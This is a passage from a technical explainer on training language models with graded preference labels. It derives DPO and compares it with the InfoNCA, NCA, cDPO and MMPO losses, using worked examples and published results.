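# Training language models on graded preference labels: weighted contrastive losses compared with DPO

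## How DPO learns from pairs, and what a graded label adds

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and so to whole responses. Developers first train it on a large body of text, then on example conversations, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Many then add preference training, in which people or another model compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. This training shifts the model towards the kind of response that is preferred. Comparisons are useful because judging two answers is usually easier than writing an ideal one.

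Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is one of the simplest ways to train a language model on preference comparisons. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers fit a separate reward model to the comparisons and then train the language model by trial and error to earn high rewards. DPO needs neither step, and its only input apart from the texts is which response was preferred. Many datasets also contain graded labels, which record how good each response is or how strongly one is preferred. A family of losses uses these grades to weight each pair or response.

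Developers still use DPO to build models. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a DPO stage after supervised fine-tuning, while *Apertus 1.5* (2026), on a Swiss open model, describes one after reinforcement learning. *Ministral 3* (2026) and *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) describe online DPO, in which the model being trained generates new responses and a reward model compares them.

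### From comparisons to a loss

A preference dataset is a list of triples: a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l. To learn from it, one needs an assumption about where the labels come from. DPO takes over the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of one response beating another depends on their two rewards:

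P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Only the difference in reward matters, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the probabilities. The model also ties the strength of a preference to its frequency, since a response with a larger lead in reward wins more often.

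The next ingredient is a statement of what the trained model should achieve. Both reinforcement learning from human feedback and DPO start from the same objective. The model, written π, should earn a high expected reward without moving far from the reference policy π_ref, the frozen copy from which training starts:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The expectation is over responses sampled from π. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average under π of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)); it is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. β sets how strongly the objective penalizes divergence from π_ref. Without this penalty, the model could drift into text on which the reward is no longer accurate, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

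This objective has an exact solution. Dividing it by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) − r(x, y)/β. Now fold the reward into the reference policy by defining a new distribution:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. With this definition, the quantity to minimise becomes KL(π ‖ π_opt) − log Z(x). Only the first term depends on π, and it reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π_opt. So the best policy is π_opt, which is the reference policy with each response made more or less likely according to its reward.

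That formula is of little direct use, because nobody can sum over every possible response to compute Z(x). The step that makes DPO work is to read it backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log(π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

The awkward term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry model, which uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The implicit reward, β times a log-ratio of probabilities, takes the reward's place, and anyone with both models can compute it. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that dropping the prompt-only term loses no generality in principle, because two reward functions that differ only by such a term produce the same preferences and the same best policy.

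Replace π_opt by the model in training, π_θ, and write h for the implicit reward gap:

h = β · log(π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β · log(π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x))

The model's own probability for the labelled preference is then ρ = σ(h). Maximum likelihood, the standard way of fitting a probability model to data, asks for the parameters that make the observed labels as probable as possible. For one pair this means minimising

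L = −log σ(h)

and the DPO loss is the average of L over the dataset. The scale of h is easy to misjudge. With β = 0.1, raising h from 0 to 2 takes a shift of 20 in the difference of log-probabilities, a factor of about 485 million in the relative odds of the two responses. A response's probability is a product over all its tokens, though, and if the preferred response had 200 tokens and carried the whole shift, each token would need to become only about 10% more likely.

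### The sample weight already inside DPO

Training moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss, so the gradient shows how far each pair moves the model. It takes two lines. The derivative of −log σ(h) with respect to h is −(1 − σ(h)), which is −(1 − ρ). The reference policy is frozen, so the gradient of h is β times the gradient of log π_θ(y_w|x) minus that of log π_θ(y_l|x). Multiplying the two:

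∇L = −β · (1 − ρ) · [∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x)]

The term in brackets gives the direction of the update, which makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. The factor 1 − ρ is a sample weight, so DPO already weights every pair, although no weight appears in the loss as written. The weight is 0.5 at h = 0, 0.12 for a pair that the model already ranks correctly with h = 2, and 0.88 for a pair that it ranks the wrong way round with h = −2. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing this factor could make the model degenerate.

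The weight measures how badly the current model gets the label wrong and does not include the strength of the preference. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) likewise point out in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* that the DPO objective uses the direction of a preference but not its strength.

The Bradley-Terry model can capture the strength of a preference through win frequencies when the data supply them. Suppose annotators compared the same two responses a hundred times and the first won sixty times. The average DPO loss over those labels is lowest at ρ = 0.6, so training would recover a mild preference without any graded label. But preference datasets often contain only one comparison per prompt, as Khorasani and colleagues note. With a single label, the loss keeps falling as h grows and ρ approaches 1, whether the winner was far better or barely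 better. A growing h doesn't guarantee that the preferred response becomes more likely, since only the difference counts. In practice, other pairs, the learning rate and the end of training limit how far h goes.

### Kinds of graded label

The most direct grade is a score for each response. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) collected 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. Four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17 for each prompt, wrote responses. GPT-4 then scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It was given all four responses to a prompt together, to keep the standard consistent, and had to write a rationale with its scores. Averaging the four aspect scores gives one number per response, and a pair's score gap is the difference between its two averages.

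DPO cannot use this dataset as it stands. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual preparation, which pairs the best response with a random one of the other three and discards the remaining two responses and all the scores. Scoring four responses also takes only four judgements, while comparing every pair takes six, and the difference grows quickly with more responses.

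Scores from a model reflect that model's errors. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 as an annotator is 86.0% accurate on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with a known better answer, well below the best reward models trained on human labels. A loss that uses the size of a score gap relies on more of GPT-4's output than one that uses only its sign, so inaccurate gap sizes would affect it more.

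Human strength ratings are a second kind of grade. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had three to five people rate most pairs on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The scale has no zero, so annotators had to choose a side unless they marked both responses as invalid. For each pair, the researchers kept the three ratings closest to one another, averaged them and rounded the result. They dropped the 10% of tasks in which those three ratings differed by more than two points and the 22% of samples whose rounded average was zero, which left 7,118 pairs.

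After those exclusions, agreement between annotators rose from 0.489 to 0.878 on a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The published strengths therefore look much more reliable than one person's rating would be, but part of the improvement came from removing pairs with no clear winner, on which a graded loss would differ most from DPO. Wang and colleagues also compared the strengths with the helpfulness scores that annotators had given each response separately, and the two correlated at 0.90. Yet annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases where two responses had the same helpfulness score, so equal scores on a coarse scale are weak evidence of a tie.

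The successor dataset, HelpSteer3, uses the same scale and nearly the same averaging on 40,476 samples covering general questions, science, code and 13 languages other than English. Its release keeps the samples with an overall rating of zero. Wang and colleagues report that ratings for general, science and code prompts cluster around "better" in either direction, while ratings for multilingual prompts peak at zero. Different contractors recruited the two groups of annotators. Easier multilingual prompts may explain some of the difference, but a "2" from one pool of annotators may not mean quite the same thing as a "2" from another.

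A third kind of grade is the share of annotators who chose each response. If seven out of ten people prefer the first response, the soft label p̂ is 0.7. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) treats this share as an estimate of the true preference probability. The estimate is rough when there are few votes. If there are three annotators and most prefer the first response, p̂ can only be 0.67 or 1.

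Where votes are missing, a labelling model's confidence can replace them. A reward model that gives the two responses scores r₁ and r₂ yields p̂ = σ(r₁ − r₂), the estimated probability that the first is preferred. Some labelling models output this probability directly. This kind of grade has been used in production training. *Ministral 3* replaced the hard winner and loser in online DPO with the probabilities from a pairwise reward model, and adjusted that model's temperature to calibrate them better. *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* describes the same idea, in which a pair that the reward model labels with 55% confidence teaches only a mild preference.

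The strength of a preference is easily confused with confidence in it. Everyone may agree that one answer is slightly better, which makes a confident label with a small gap, or a prompt may be so vague that people split evenly over two very different answers. The Bradley-Terry model can't represent either case because it makes the probability of winning a fixed function of the reward difference. Khorasani and colleagues relax this by dividing the difference by a noise level that varies from prompt to prompt. Most methods treat strength and confidence as one quantity when they convert scores into probabilities or strengths into margins.

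Developers can also get a large quality gap without grading individual pairs, by taking the preferred response from a large model and the rejected one from a much smaller model. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that 125,000 of the DPO pairs used to train Olmo 3 were made this way. A 32-billion-parameter model wrote every preferred response, and a 0.6-billion-parameter model from the same family wrote every rejected one.

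### Where a grade can enter the loss

The grade can enter the loss in several places. In the formulas below, w is a positive weight and m is a margin, both computed from the grade.

- A multiplier on the loss, −w · log σ(h), has the effect of repeating strongly graded pairs in the data.
- A factor inside the sigmoid, −log σ(w · h), rescales the implicit reward gap before σ turns it into a probability.
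- A margin, −log σ(h − m), keeps the loss high until the implicit reward gap has passed m.
- A target probability, −p̂ · log σ(h) − (1 − p̂) · log σ(−h), puts the lowest loss at ρ = p̂.
- Membership of a preferred set sorts a prompt's responses at a cut-off, such as their mean score, and contrasts the upper group with the lower.

For a single pair with p̂ below 1, the pairwise forms differ in where the loss is lowest. With a multiplier, an inside factor or a margin, the loss keeps falling as h grows without limit, as in DPO, and only the strength of the training push changes. With a target probability, the loss is lowest at a finite h, and if ρ overshoots p̂, the gradient changes sign and training narrows the gap between the two responses.

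### One prompt, four responses

Suppose a judge scores four responses to one prompt, A, B, C and D, at 9, 8, 6 and 3 out of ten. A and B are nearly tied, with a score gap of 1, while A is clearly better than D, with a gap of 6. Methods that turn scores into weights or probabilities first divide them by a score temperature α, here 3. A smaller α would favour the top score more strongly. Applying σ to the divided gaps gives a soft label of σ(1/3) = 0.58 for A and B, and σ(6/3) = 0.88 for A and D.

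At the first training step, the model is identical to the reference policy. Every log-ratio is zero, so all four implicit rewards are zero, and each pair has h = 0 and ρ = 0.5. DPO therefore gives all six pairs, including A–B and A–D, the same weight of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, whatever their scores.

Later in training the weights separate, but the larger weight does not necessarily go to the pair with the larger score gap. Suppose the clear pair has reached h = 2, because D has obvious faults that are easy to learn, while the near tie is at h = 0.2. The DPO weights are now 0.12 for A–D and 0.45 for A–B. Almost four times as much weight falls on the pair where the choice matters least and where a careless judge is most likely to have picked the wrong winner. How often this happens in real training runs is an empirical question, but DPO's weight does not distinguish a hard pair that is worth learning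 from one that is hard because there is little to learn.

### Win rates and judge models

Researchers mostly use win rates to test whether a graded loss produces a better model than DPO. Two models answer the same prompts, a judge picks the better answer to each, and a model's win rate is the share of prompts on which its answer wins. A tie-adjusted win rate usually counts a tie as half a win. The judge can be a person but is far more often a strong language model, or a reward model that scores both answers.

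A win rate means little unless the opponent and the judge are stated. An 8-billion-parameter model trained by Khorasani and colleagues has a tie-adjusted win rate of 68.0% against its DPO counterpart, with a reward model as judge. On AlpacaEval, a public set of test prompts, the same model has a win rate of 21.6% against answers by GPT-4-Turbo, with GPT-4.1 as judge.

Judge models also have known biases. They tend to favour long answers, which is why the length-controlled win rate corrects statistically for length. They are also influenced by the order in which answers are presented. Wang and colleagues cite 2023 measurements of this position bias ranging from 25% to 75% for GPT-4 and Claude, compared with a difference of about 5 percentage points among their own human annotators. Running each comparison in both orders reduces the problem. GPT-4 also overrates its own answers and those of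 models trained to respond like it, which Wang and colleagues raise as an objection to using it as an annotator.

That last bias matters for graded losses because much of the evidence for them dates from 2024, when researchers commonly trained on UltraFeedback, which contains GPT-4 scores, and then used GPT-4 to judge the results. A method that follows the scores more closely could win partly by matching GPT-4's preferences, and a higher win rate alone cannot rule that out. Results with human labels, a judge from another model family, or tasks with checkable answers are better evidence.

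## InfoNCA and NCA: scores turned into weights over several responses

When developers prepare UltraFeedback for DPO, they drop two of the four responses to each prompt and all of the scores. Chen and colleagues proposed two losses, InfoNCA and NCA, that use all four responses and their scores. InfoNCA compares the responses to a prompt with one another, while NCA treats each response separately. Both use the same weights. The difference between them is relevant to a well-known oddity of DPO, which is that training often makes the preferred responses less likely.

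### Noise contrastive estimation

Both losses build on noise contrastive estimation, a statistical method for fitting models when there are too many possible outcomes to sum over. In the DPO derivation, that sum is Z(x), which runs over all possible responses. Noise contrastive estimation avoids the sum by mixing real data with noise from a known distribution and training a classifier to tell them apart. If half of the items are real, the best possible classifier gives odds that an item is real equal to its probability under the data distribution divided by its probability under the noise distribution. Multiplying those odds by the known noise probability gives the item's probability under the data distribution without computing the sum.

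A later variant, InfoNCE, trains a classifier to pick out one real item from several noise items. CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, was trained with a loss of this kind.

In preference training, the reference policy supplies the noise and an ideal policy stands in for the data:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/α) / Z(x)

This has the same form as the solution of the KL-penalised objective, with the score temperature α in place of β. In InfoNCA and NCA, β only scales the implicit reward.

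### InfoNCA: picking out the ideal response

Suppose that someone lays out K responses to a prompt in a row. One comes from π_opt and the others from π_ref, and the ideal one is equally likely to be in any position. If it is in position i, the probability of the whole row is π_opt(y_i|x) times the product of π_ref(y_j|x) over all the other positions. Multiplying and dividing by π_ref(y_i|x) gives

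[π_opt(y_i|x) / π_ref(y_i|x)] · Π_j π_ref(y_j|x)

The product now runs over the whole row, so it is the same for every i and cancels when Bayes' rule compares the positions. The ratio in brackets equals exp(r_i/α)/Z(x), where r_i is the score of response i, and Z(x) cancels for the same reason. The probability that response i is the ideal one is therefore

w_i = exp(r_i/α) / Σ_j exp(r_j/α)

This formula is the softmax function. It depends on the scores and on nothing else.

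The language model can answer the same question. Write s_i for the implicit reward of response i. With the model in the place of π_opt, its answer is

q_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

Nobody can draw samples from π_opt to set up this guessing game, but an average over samples from π_opt equals an average over samples from π_ref in which each response counts in proportion to π_opt/π_ref. Ordinary responses will do, provided that the loss weights them by exp(r/α)/Z(x). Estimating Z(x) from the K responses at hand turns those factors into w_i, and the loss becomes

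L_InfoNCA = −Σ_i w_i · log q_i

This is cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, with the softmax of the scores as its target. It is lowest when q_i = w_i for every response, which means s_i = r_i/α + C. The constant C can be any number, which leads to the problem of falling likelihoods.

DPO is the special case of InfoNCA with two responses and α approaching zero. The weight of the better response then goes to 1 and that of the worse one to 0, so the loss reduces to −log[exp(s_w) / (exp(s_w) + exp(s_l))], which is −log σ(s_w − s_l), or −log σ(h). This derivation doesn't use the Bradley-Terry model. If α stays above zero, the target of the two-response loss is the soft label σ((r_w − r_l)/α), a case that MMPO and RPO also cover.

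The guarantee that the loss leads to π_opt holds only with unlimited data and model capacity, and with candidates from the reference policy. UltraFeedback doesn't meet the last condition because its responses come from a pool of other models. The derivation motivates the loss, but it doesn't guarantee the outcome of a real training run.

### NCA: judging each response alone

NCA changes the guessing game. Someone tosses a coin, draws a single response from either π_opt or π_ref, and asks which policy wrote it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it came from π_opt is

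π_opt(y|x) / (π_opt(y|x) + π_ref(y|x)) = exp(r/α) / (Z(x) + exp(r/α))

This time Z(x) doesn't cancel, because there is no second response to compare with. The model has to absorb it into the implicit reward, so that s represents the actual log-ratio between the trained model and the reference policy, scaled by β. The model's answer is then σ(s). Maximum likelihood raises log σ(s) on samples from π_opt and log σ(−s) on samples from π_ref, and the same reweighting as before gives

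L_NCA = −Σ_i [w_i · log σ(s_i) + (1/K) · log σ(−s_i)]

The first term pushes the implicit reward s_i of response i up with a force of w_i · (1 − σ(s_i)), and the second pushes it down with a force of σ(s_i)/K. Only the upward force depends on the response's score, through w_i. The two forces balance at s_i = log(K · w_i), so a response ends up with a higher probability than under the reference policy if its weight exceeds 1/K, and a lower one if its weight is below 1/K.

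For plain pairs, with α close to zero, the loss becomes

−log σ(s_w) − ½ log σ(−s_w) − ½ log σ(−s_l)

The loss now pushes the preferred response toward s_w = log 2, where it is 1,024 times as likely as under the reference policy if β = 0.1. The loss only pushes the rejected response down, and this push weakens as s_l falls. DPO has no equilibrium for either response.

### The two losses on the shared example

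With scores of 9, 8, 6 and 3 and α = 3, the softmax gives responses A, B, C and D weights of about 0.45, 0.32, 0.17 and 0.06. At the first training step all four implicit rewards are zero, so q_i = 0.25 and σ(s_i) = 0.5. The negative gradient of the loss with respect to each implicit reward is then w_i − 0.25 for InfoNCA and half that for NCA.

| Response | Score | Weight | First push, InfoNCA | First push, NCA | Implicit reward at NCA's minimum |
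|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0.45 | +0.20 | +0.10 | +0.59 |
| B | 8 | 0.32 | +0.07 | +0.04 | +0.26 |
| C | 6 | 0.17 | −0.08 | −0.04 | −0.41 |
| D | 3 | 0.06 | −0.19 | −0.09 | −1.41 |

Both losses push A and B up and C and D down, in the same proportions. DPO on the pair A–B would instead push B down as strongly as it pushes A up, even though the judge gave B eight out of ten.

The two losses behave differently once the implicit rewards have moved, because InfoNCA fixes the likelihoods only relative to one another, whereas NCA also fixes their level. Suppose training has reached NCA's minimum and something then lowers all four implicit rewards by 3. InfoNCA's q_i depends only on differences between the rewards, so its loss is unchanged and it exerts no force. NCA now pushes A upwards with a force of 0.39, about four times as strong as at the start, and even D gets a small upward push.

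Chen and colleagues use an imaginary model with only four possible responses to show what can go wrong. The training data contains a single pair, in which a response scored 10 is preferred to one scored 3. The other two responses, one good and one bad, never appear in the data. The table gives three possible results of training, with both losses calculated for β = 1.

| | Winner (score 10) | Loser (score 3) | Unseen, good (score 7) | Unseen, bad (score 0) | Average score | DPO loss | NCA loss |
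|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 50% | 5% | 5% | 5.85 | 0.693 | 1.386 |
| Result 1 | 20% | 10% | 5% | 65% | 2.65 | 0.336 | 1.393 |
| Result 2 | 20% | 10% | 65% | 5% | 6.85 | 0.336 | 1.393 |
| Result 3 | 60% | 30% | 5% | 5% | 7.25 | 0.336 | 1.204 |

The DPO loss is the same for all three results and much lower than with no training, even for the result in which the model mostly gives the worst answer. The NCA loss for results 1 and 2 is slightly higher than with no training. It is also the same for both, because it includes no information about the unseen responses. NCA protects the model only by keeping probability on responses that somebody has judged.

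### Results on UltraFeedback

In the main experiment, Chen and colleagues took a version of Mistral-7B that had already had supervised fine-tuning and trained it for one epoch on UltraFeedback, updating only a small set of added parameters. They compared the new losses with standard DPO, which used one pair of responses per prompt, and with two forms of DPO that used all four responses. One form pairs the best response with each of the other three, and the other uses all six possible pairs with equal weight.

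GPT-4 judged the models on two benchmarks. On MT-bench, it marked their answers to two-turn questions out of ten, and on an early version of AlpacaEval, it compared their answers with those of an older model. People also compared the models' MT-bench answers with those of a model trained with standard DPO.

| Training | MT-bench | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | Human win rate against DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
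| Supervised fine-tuning only | 6.45 | 85.20 | – |
| DPO, one pair | 7.34 | 90.60 | 50.0 |
| DPO, best against each other response | 7.22 | 91.60 | 58.1 |
| DPO, all six pairs | 7.38 | 90.29 | 48.1 |
| InfoNCA | 7.63 | 92.35 | 56.9 |
| NCA | 7.52 | 90.31 | 59.4 |

InfoNCA leads on both automatic tests. NCA beats DPO on MT-bench and matches it on AlpacaEval. The gains are modest compared with what other pairwise losses achieved in the same experiment. IPO, which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one, reached 7.45 on MT-bench, and KTO, which labels single responses as desirable or undesirable, reached 91.93% on AlpacaEval.

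GPT-4 produced the scores in the training data and also judged both automatic tests, so the bias described earlier applies here. Chen and colleagues chose tests judged by GPT-4 so that the evaluation would match the definition of the rewards.

The human comparison avoids this problem, but it is small. MT-bench has 80 questions with two turns each, and every percentage in the last column corresponds to a whole number of wins out of 160. At that sample size, the standard error is about 4 percentage points. NCA's 59.4% is fairly good evidence of an improvement over DPO, and InfoNCA's 56.9% is weaker evidence. The gap between NCA and the DPO variant with three pairs is two judgements.

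### More responses or finer grades

InfoNCA and NCA differ from standard DPO in using more responses per prompt and in using the sizes of the scores. Chen and colleagues isolated the effect of using more responses by keeping the best response to each prompt and varying the number of others. InfoNCA's MT-bench score, out of 100, rose from 73.8 with two responses to 75.9 with three and 76.3 with four, while NCA's rose from 73.2 to 73.3 and 75.2. AlpacaEval results changed less regularly, from 90.7% to 90.2% and 92.4% for InfoNCA, and from 89.9% to 90.3% and 90.3% for NCA. The average over both methods and both tests rose from 81.9 to 82.4 and 83.5.

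*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) repeats the test with other benchmarks, training the same kind of model with NCA on two and on four responses per prompt. Using more responses again improved results, with four beating two on five of six benchmarks with checkable answers and raising the average from 37.8 to 38.4. The paper's own method, PRO, gained about as much from the extra responses. GPT-4 didn't judge the answers, so these gains can't be explained by a judge favoring the same qualities as the scores used in training.

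There is much less evidence that the sizes of the scores helped. The default α in Chen and colleagues' experiments was 0.01, on scores from 0 to 10. At that temperature, a lead of only 0.05 gives the best response over 99% of the weight it shares with the runner-up. In the shared example, A would have practically all the weight, and the first step would push B, C and D down equally. The scores then do little more than identify the best response. The published results are consistent with this. InfoNCA with two responses should be almost identical to DPO at so low a temperature, and it scored 73.8 on MT-bench and 90.7% on AlpacaEval, compared with 73.4 and 90.6% for DPO. Chen and colleagues also tried values of α up to 3.33 and found that performance depended less on α than on β.

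Of the two extended forms of DPO, the one that pairs the best response with each of the others pushes in exactly the same proportions at the first step as InfoNCA with a tiny α, and human judges liked the two about equally. The other form uses all six pairs, and pushes each response up for every pair it wins and down for every pair it loses. In the shared example, the totals are +1.5 for A, +0.5 for B, −0.5 for C and −1.5 for D. A near tie counts as much as a clear win, so these totals don't depend on the sizes of the gaps, and the second-best response is always pushed up, even if it is poor.

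Adding every pair at equal weight tripled the number of comparisons per response and appears to have brought no overall benefit. This form of DPO scored within noise of standard DPO, slightly higher on MT-bench and slightly lower elsewhere. Chen and colleagues call it harmful and attribute the result to its lack of a convergence guarantee. Both claims seem too strong, given how close the scores are and that the three-pair form lacks the guarantee too.

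### Reasoning tasks with plain pairs

The largest differences between NCA and DPO come from an experiment without grades. Chen and colleagues used the pairwise form of NCA on preference pairs from UltraInteract, a dataset for reasoning tasks, and from UltraFeedback. The results show the effect of the loss but don't measure the effect of graded labels.

After preference training, Mistral-7B and the larger Mixtral-8×7B were tested on eight benchmarks of mathematics, coding and general reasoning. Mixtral-8×7B averaged 56.3 before preference training, 50.1 after DPO and 57.9 after NCA. The drop after DPO was concentrated in a few benchmarks. Accuracy fell from 85.9% to 67.3% on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 61.0% to 47.6% on HumanEval, a coding test. After NCA, the model scored 86.8% on SVAMP and 62.8% on HumanEval.

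The 7B model averaged 24.5 before training, 25.5 with DPO and 35.7 with NCA. Most of NCA's gain comes from SVAMP and ASDiv, two sets of simple word problems, where it added over 38 points each. NCA lowered the HumanEval score from 28.1% to 26.8%.

These benchmarks need no judge, but using β = 0.1 for every run weakens the comparison. Chen and colleagues found in their UltraFeedback experiments that DPO can collapse at some settings where NCA remains stable, so a better setting might have reduced DPO's drop in performance on the 8×7B model. The results suggest that NCA is less sensitive to tuning on this data, but it is less clear how far NCA would beat a well-tuned DPO.

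Guo and colleagues did tune β separately for each method, though they used UltraFeedback pairs rather than reasoning data. Their results are mixed. NCA beat DPO on MT-bench, 6.03 to 5.52, and on IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions, 26.4 to 19.2. DPO beat NCA on the ARC science questions, 61.8 to 58.6, and on length-controlled win rate in AlpacaEval 2, 18.4% to 17.2%. Both were slightly worse than the starting model on a mathematics benchmark where all the scores were around 1%. In another experiment, with human preference labels, the Pythia-6.9B model and DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, DPO's answers became much longer during training while its win rate fell, and NCA clearly did better.

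Chen and colleagues recommend NCA for mathematics and coding, where good answers are rare and staying close to the preferred response matters. They think DPO may suit open-ended tasks better. A model that stays close to the preferred response can also repeat its mistakes. One of their examples asks how often the word "a" occurs in "a green double decker bus sitting on top of a parking lot". The preferred response, which has a score of 9, says three, but the correct answer is two. The NCA model also answered three, and the DPO model answered eleven.

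### Why preferred responses become less likely

Chen and colleagues found that the likelihood of preferred responses fell during training with DPO and InfoNCA but rose with NCA. They suggest that it fell because contrastive losses adjust only relative likelihoods, and that this decline explains DPO's poor reasoning results. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that preferred and rejected responses both lose likelihood on test data as well as on training data.

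Later work by Guo and colleagues supports one half of this explanation, that a loss depending only on h leaves the common level of the two responses free. They call this "likelihood underdetermination". They add that DPO's sample weight vanishes once the gap is large, so nothing brings the likelihoods back up if training on other examples has lowered them. Their measurements also agree with those of Chen and colleagues. The implicit reward of preferred responses rose at first and then declined steadily under DPO, while it stayed positive under NCA.

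They disagree about the cause. Guo and colleagues show that DPO's loss, averaged over all possible responses, splits into two parts. One raises or lowers each response's implicit reward according to how often the response wins, and the other pulls all the implicit rewards towards one another. When the second part covers every possible response, it determines the level of each reward. In practice it covers only the two labelled responses, so their rewards can rise or fall together without affecting it. Their pairwise version of PRO keeps the DPO loss and adds terms that pull each of the two implicit rewards towards zero, and preferred responses then stay more likely than before training. So a contrastive loss can avoid the problem if the implicit rewards are also tied to the reference policy's level. NCA's opposing terms also tie them to that level, but in a different way.

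The loss doesn't fix the overall level of the likelihoods, but that doesn't explain why they fall when they could also rise together. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained models on a single prompt with one-token answers, which rules out interference between examples. The probability of the preferred answer still dropped, by between 0.21 and 0.96. When one small model learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and that of "Yes" rose. According to their analysis, if the network represents two responses in nearly the same way, lowering the probability of one also lowers that of the other.

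Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals of unsafe requests cut its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Razin and colleagues found that removing the pairs with the most similar representations prevented this better than adding a supervised term that directly raises the preferred response's probability. This is evidence that the absolute probability of the preferred response is not the whole problem, though a supervised term differs from NCA.

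A second mechanism is the downward push itself. Earlier work showed that when training lowers the probability of one answer, the freed probability tends to go to the answer that was already most likely. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) build on this in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*. They kept the DPO loss and changed only how the optimiser computes its steps, and the probability of preferred responses rose, which suggests that the loss alone is not responsible. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) reaches a similar view for models that also process images, and attributes the problem to an unregulated gradient on rejected responses that were already easy to reject.

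The number of examples matters too. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), one training step on one pair made the preferred response more likely, but updates from many pairs interfered with one another and could reverse the gain. This seems to conflict with the single-prompt experiments of Razin and colleagues, perhaps because they trained for longer and used near-synonyms as answers.

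The fall is unavoidable only if the preferred responses are typical of what the reference policy writes, which is more likely after supervised fine-tuning on those same responses. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises an argument that the fall is inevitable because the average log-ratio between the trained model and the reference policy, taken over the reference policy's own responses, equals minus a KL divergence and so can never be positive. But that average includes both good and bad responses, so the log-ratio can still be positive for the good ones. At NCA's minimum in the shared example, the implicit rewards for A and B are both positive, although the mean is −0.24.

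Some researchers doubt that the fall in the preferred response's probability needs to be prevented. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists methods that keep this probability up, but also APO-down, which deliberately lowers the probability of both responses and lowers the rejected one's further. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) argues that learning to follow general instructions spreads probability over many acceptable answers, which takes some away from preferred responses near the reference policy's peaks. If so, a fall does little harm where many answers are good and much more where only one is correct, which would fit DPO's uneven results on UltraFeedback and UltraInteract.

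## MMPO and RPO: matching the size of the score gap

For a single pair, InfoNCA's softmax weights reduce to one number, the soft label p̂. Researchers have derived the resulting loss in several ways and under several names. Every version sets a finite target for the implicit reward gap, so training stops widening the gap once it reaches that target.

### Conservative DPO

Eric Mitchell proposed conservative DPO (cDPO) in 2023 for datasets in which some labels are wrong. If a label is right with probability p̂, the loss counts the pair as labelled with weight p̂ and the same pair with its label reversed with weight 1 − p̂:

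L = −p̂ · log σ(h) − (1 − p̂) · log σ(−h)

One soft label thus does the work of repeated votes on the same pair, of which a share p̂ went to the preferred response.

Differentiating with respect to h gives −p̂ · (1 − ρ) + (1 − p̂) · ρ. The two products p̂ρ cancel, which leaves −(p̂ − ρ), and the full gradient is

∇L = −β · (p̂ − ρ) · [∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x)]

The only change from DPO is that the sample weight is p̂ − ρ instead of 1 − ρ. The weight shrinks to zero as the model's preference probability ρ approaches the soft label p̂. If ρ exceeds p̂, the weight turns negative and training narrows the score gap h. Solving σ(h) = p̂ gives the stopping point, h = log(p̂ / (1 − p̂)), which is unique because the second derivative of the loss, ρ(1 − ρ), is always positive.

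In its original form, cDPO uses the same p̂ for the whole dataset. If a developer thinks a tenth of the labels are wrong, every pair gets p̂ = 0.9 and stops at h = 2.2, whether the two responses are nearly tied or far apart.

### MMPO: a soft label for each pair

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, compute a separate soft label for each pair from its score gap. Their method, MMPO, uses the cDPO loss with

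p̂ = σ(γ · (r_w − r_l))

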